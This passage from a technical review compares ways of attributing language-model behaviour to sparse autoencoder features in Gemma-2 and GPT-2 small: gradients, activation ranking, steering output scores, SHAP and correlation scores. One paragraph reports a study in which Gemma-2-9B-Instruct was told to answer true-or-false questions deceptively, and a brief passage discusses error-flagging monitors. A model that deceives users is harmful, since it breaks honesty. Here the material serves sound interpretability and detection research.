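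In Gemma-2-2B, however, the sets chosen by FDFI had the larger effect, by 0.209 on average. The gradient sets did better in the other three models and in 23 of the 28 combinations. But when the researchers allowed for the choice of tasks, the 95% interval for the overall difference ran from −0.179 to 1.441. Because that interval includes zero, the experiment doesn't establish that gradients choose better sets than FDFI does.

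The test also somewhat favours gradients, because the gradient sets maximise the estimated total effect of ablation, which is nearly what the test measures. The other scores weren't designed for this purpose. A larger effect can be in either direction, so it doesn't mean that the features support the right answer.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

*Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared ranking features of Gemma 2 9B Instruct by average activation alone with ranking them by activation multiplied by the gradient of the model's answer. On reading-comprehension questions that the model had answered correctly, zeroing the ten features with the highest activations left 91.8% of the answers intact, while zeroing the ten with the highest combined scores left 51.2%. Zeroing only the top feature left 94.8% and 80.5% intact, respectively. These results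 support the view that strong activation is a poor measure of contribution.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate the text that activates a feature from the text that the feature produces. They first multiply the feature's direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens it promotes most directly. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature turned up strongly, and calculate

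$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|\mathcal{V}|}\Big)\, p$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, $r$ is its rank among all the model's predictions and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the size of the vocabulary. A feature scores close to 1 if turning it up makes one of its tokens nearly certain.

Two features of Gemma-2-2B show the contrast:

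| Feature | Input score | Output score | Effect of turning it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, "primary" | 0.822 | 0.000005 | Nothing at moderate strength, then repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary" |
| Layer 22, "hair" | 0 | 0.808 | Fluent text about a girl's hair, then repeated "hair" if pushed too far |

Among 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the model, and output scores were high in the last third. Both tended to be low in the layers between.

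Steering worked better when Arad and colleagues kept only features with high output scores. Each generated text then contained an average of 1.1 to 1.4 of the feature's tokens, up from about 0.5 or 0.6. This test is partly circular, because the output score also measures how strongly a feature promotes those tokens. The improvement remained when they looked only at later layers, so the score does more than identify features from late layers.

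AxBench, a public benchmark for steering, is a more independent test because it rates whether the model's text expresses a concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The scores below are for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
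| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues' filter multiplied the AxBench score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31, compared with their own rerun of the unfiltered baseline. The nearly threefold gain they describe is relative to the originally reported scores. Asking the model to write about the concept still worked much better than steering with the filtered features at either layer.

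The output score also measures the effect of artificially activating a feature in a neutral sentence, rather than the feature's contribution to a task. The repeated-name features that Kissane and colleagues found in layer 5 contribute to IOI, but they would probably score near zero because they change where later attention heads attend instead of promoting particular words.

A test on truthfulness is more favourable to activation-based evidence. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely their directions align with a probe for truth, and separately by the gradient of the model's answer. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one.

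They then ablated sets of 16 features. Ablating features in both rankings changed 13.0% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for features favoured only by the probe and 1.0% for random features. They also chose a set to reproduce the probe's output, taking into account how strongly each feature fires but using no gradients of the model's answer. Ablating this set changed 17.6% of the answers, so the first probe ranking was weak at least partly because it ignored activations.

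### SHAP values and sentiment in GPT-2 small

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested a more elaborate way of dividing a prediction among features. SHAP assigns each input its average effect on a prediction over all the orders in which one could add the inputs. For a linear classifier whose inputs it treats as independent, this reduces to

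$$\phi_j = w_j\,(f_j - \bar f_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the weight on feature $j$, $f_j$ is its activation and $\bar f_j$ is its average activation. A feature with weight 0.5 that fires at 4 when its average is 1 therefore receives 1.5.

One study trained classifiers to use the activations of a 32,768-feature SAE at layer 7 of GPT-2 small to predict whether movie reviews are positive. It compared the classifiers' SHAP values with the effects of changing the features inside GPT-2, measured by the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". Because SHAP explains the classifier rather than GPT-2, even a perfect explanation could fail to match those effects.

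Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP value had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the size of the steering effect when SHAP was applied to a linear classifier, and 0.28 when it was applied to a small neural network. The sign of the SHAP value did not reliably predict the direction of the effect, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically significant. Most of the associations tested were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. SHAP and two gradient-based methods, all applied to the neural network, had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. Methods can therefore agree because they explain the same classifier, even if they are wrong about the language model.

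Xie and Al-Moubayed created cases with a known answer by either appending a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence or deleting a sentence's only sentiment word. They then tested whether SHAP could pick out the features whose activation had changed. The AUC was 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions, the latter barely better than chance.

They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The position of the edits may also matter, because the classifier uses only the last token. An appended clause puts the sentiment word next to that token, whereas a deleted word could have been anywhere in the sentence. In either case, a low SHAP value is weak evidence that a feature had no part in a change.

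### What correlation scores are good for

Correlation scores are still a way to find candidates for ablation with little compute. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit, feature 10,036 averaged 2.75 when GPT-2 small was right and 1.19 when it was wrong. Neuronpedia describes the feature as related to granting or offering something, which fits sentences about giving. That makes it worth ablating, though they haven't done so.

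Simple scores can also find influential features. In Gemma-2-2B, the sets that Guo and colleagues chose by the difference between group averages had almost exactly the same effect as those chosen by gradient. But the sets chosen by group averages did worse in the other three models, and *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that picking the features with the highest statistical scores isn't the best way to choose features for steering. A shortlist based on such scores should therefore include more features than a researcher expects to keep. It will also miss any feature that fires equally strongly on every prompt.

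A monitor that flags likely errors can rely on a feature that correlates with them without causing them, as long as the correlation holds where the monitor is used. The keys feature would be useless on prompts about other objects, and a classifier on raw activations predicts failure at least as well.

Correlations can also expose problems in a test set. The eight objects in the IOI prompts were supposed to be interchangeable, but GPT-2 small's failure rate ranged from 0% to 93.3% depending on the object. Moghadasi and Ghaderi noticed this only because feature 17,491 stood out. They recommend reporting IOI results separately for each object, or leaving out objects whose names have another common meaning.
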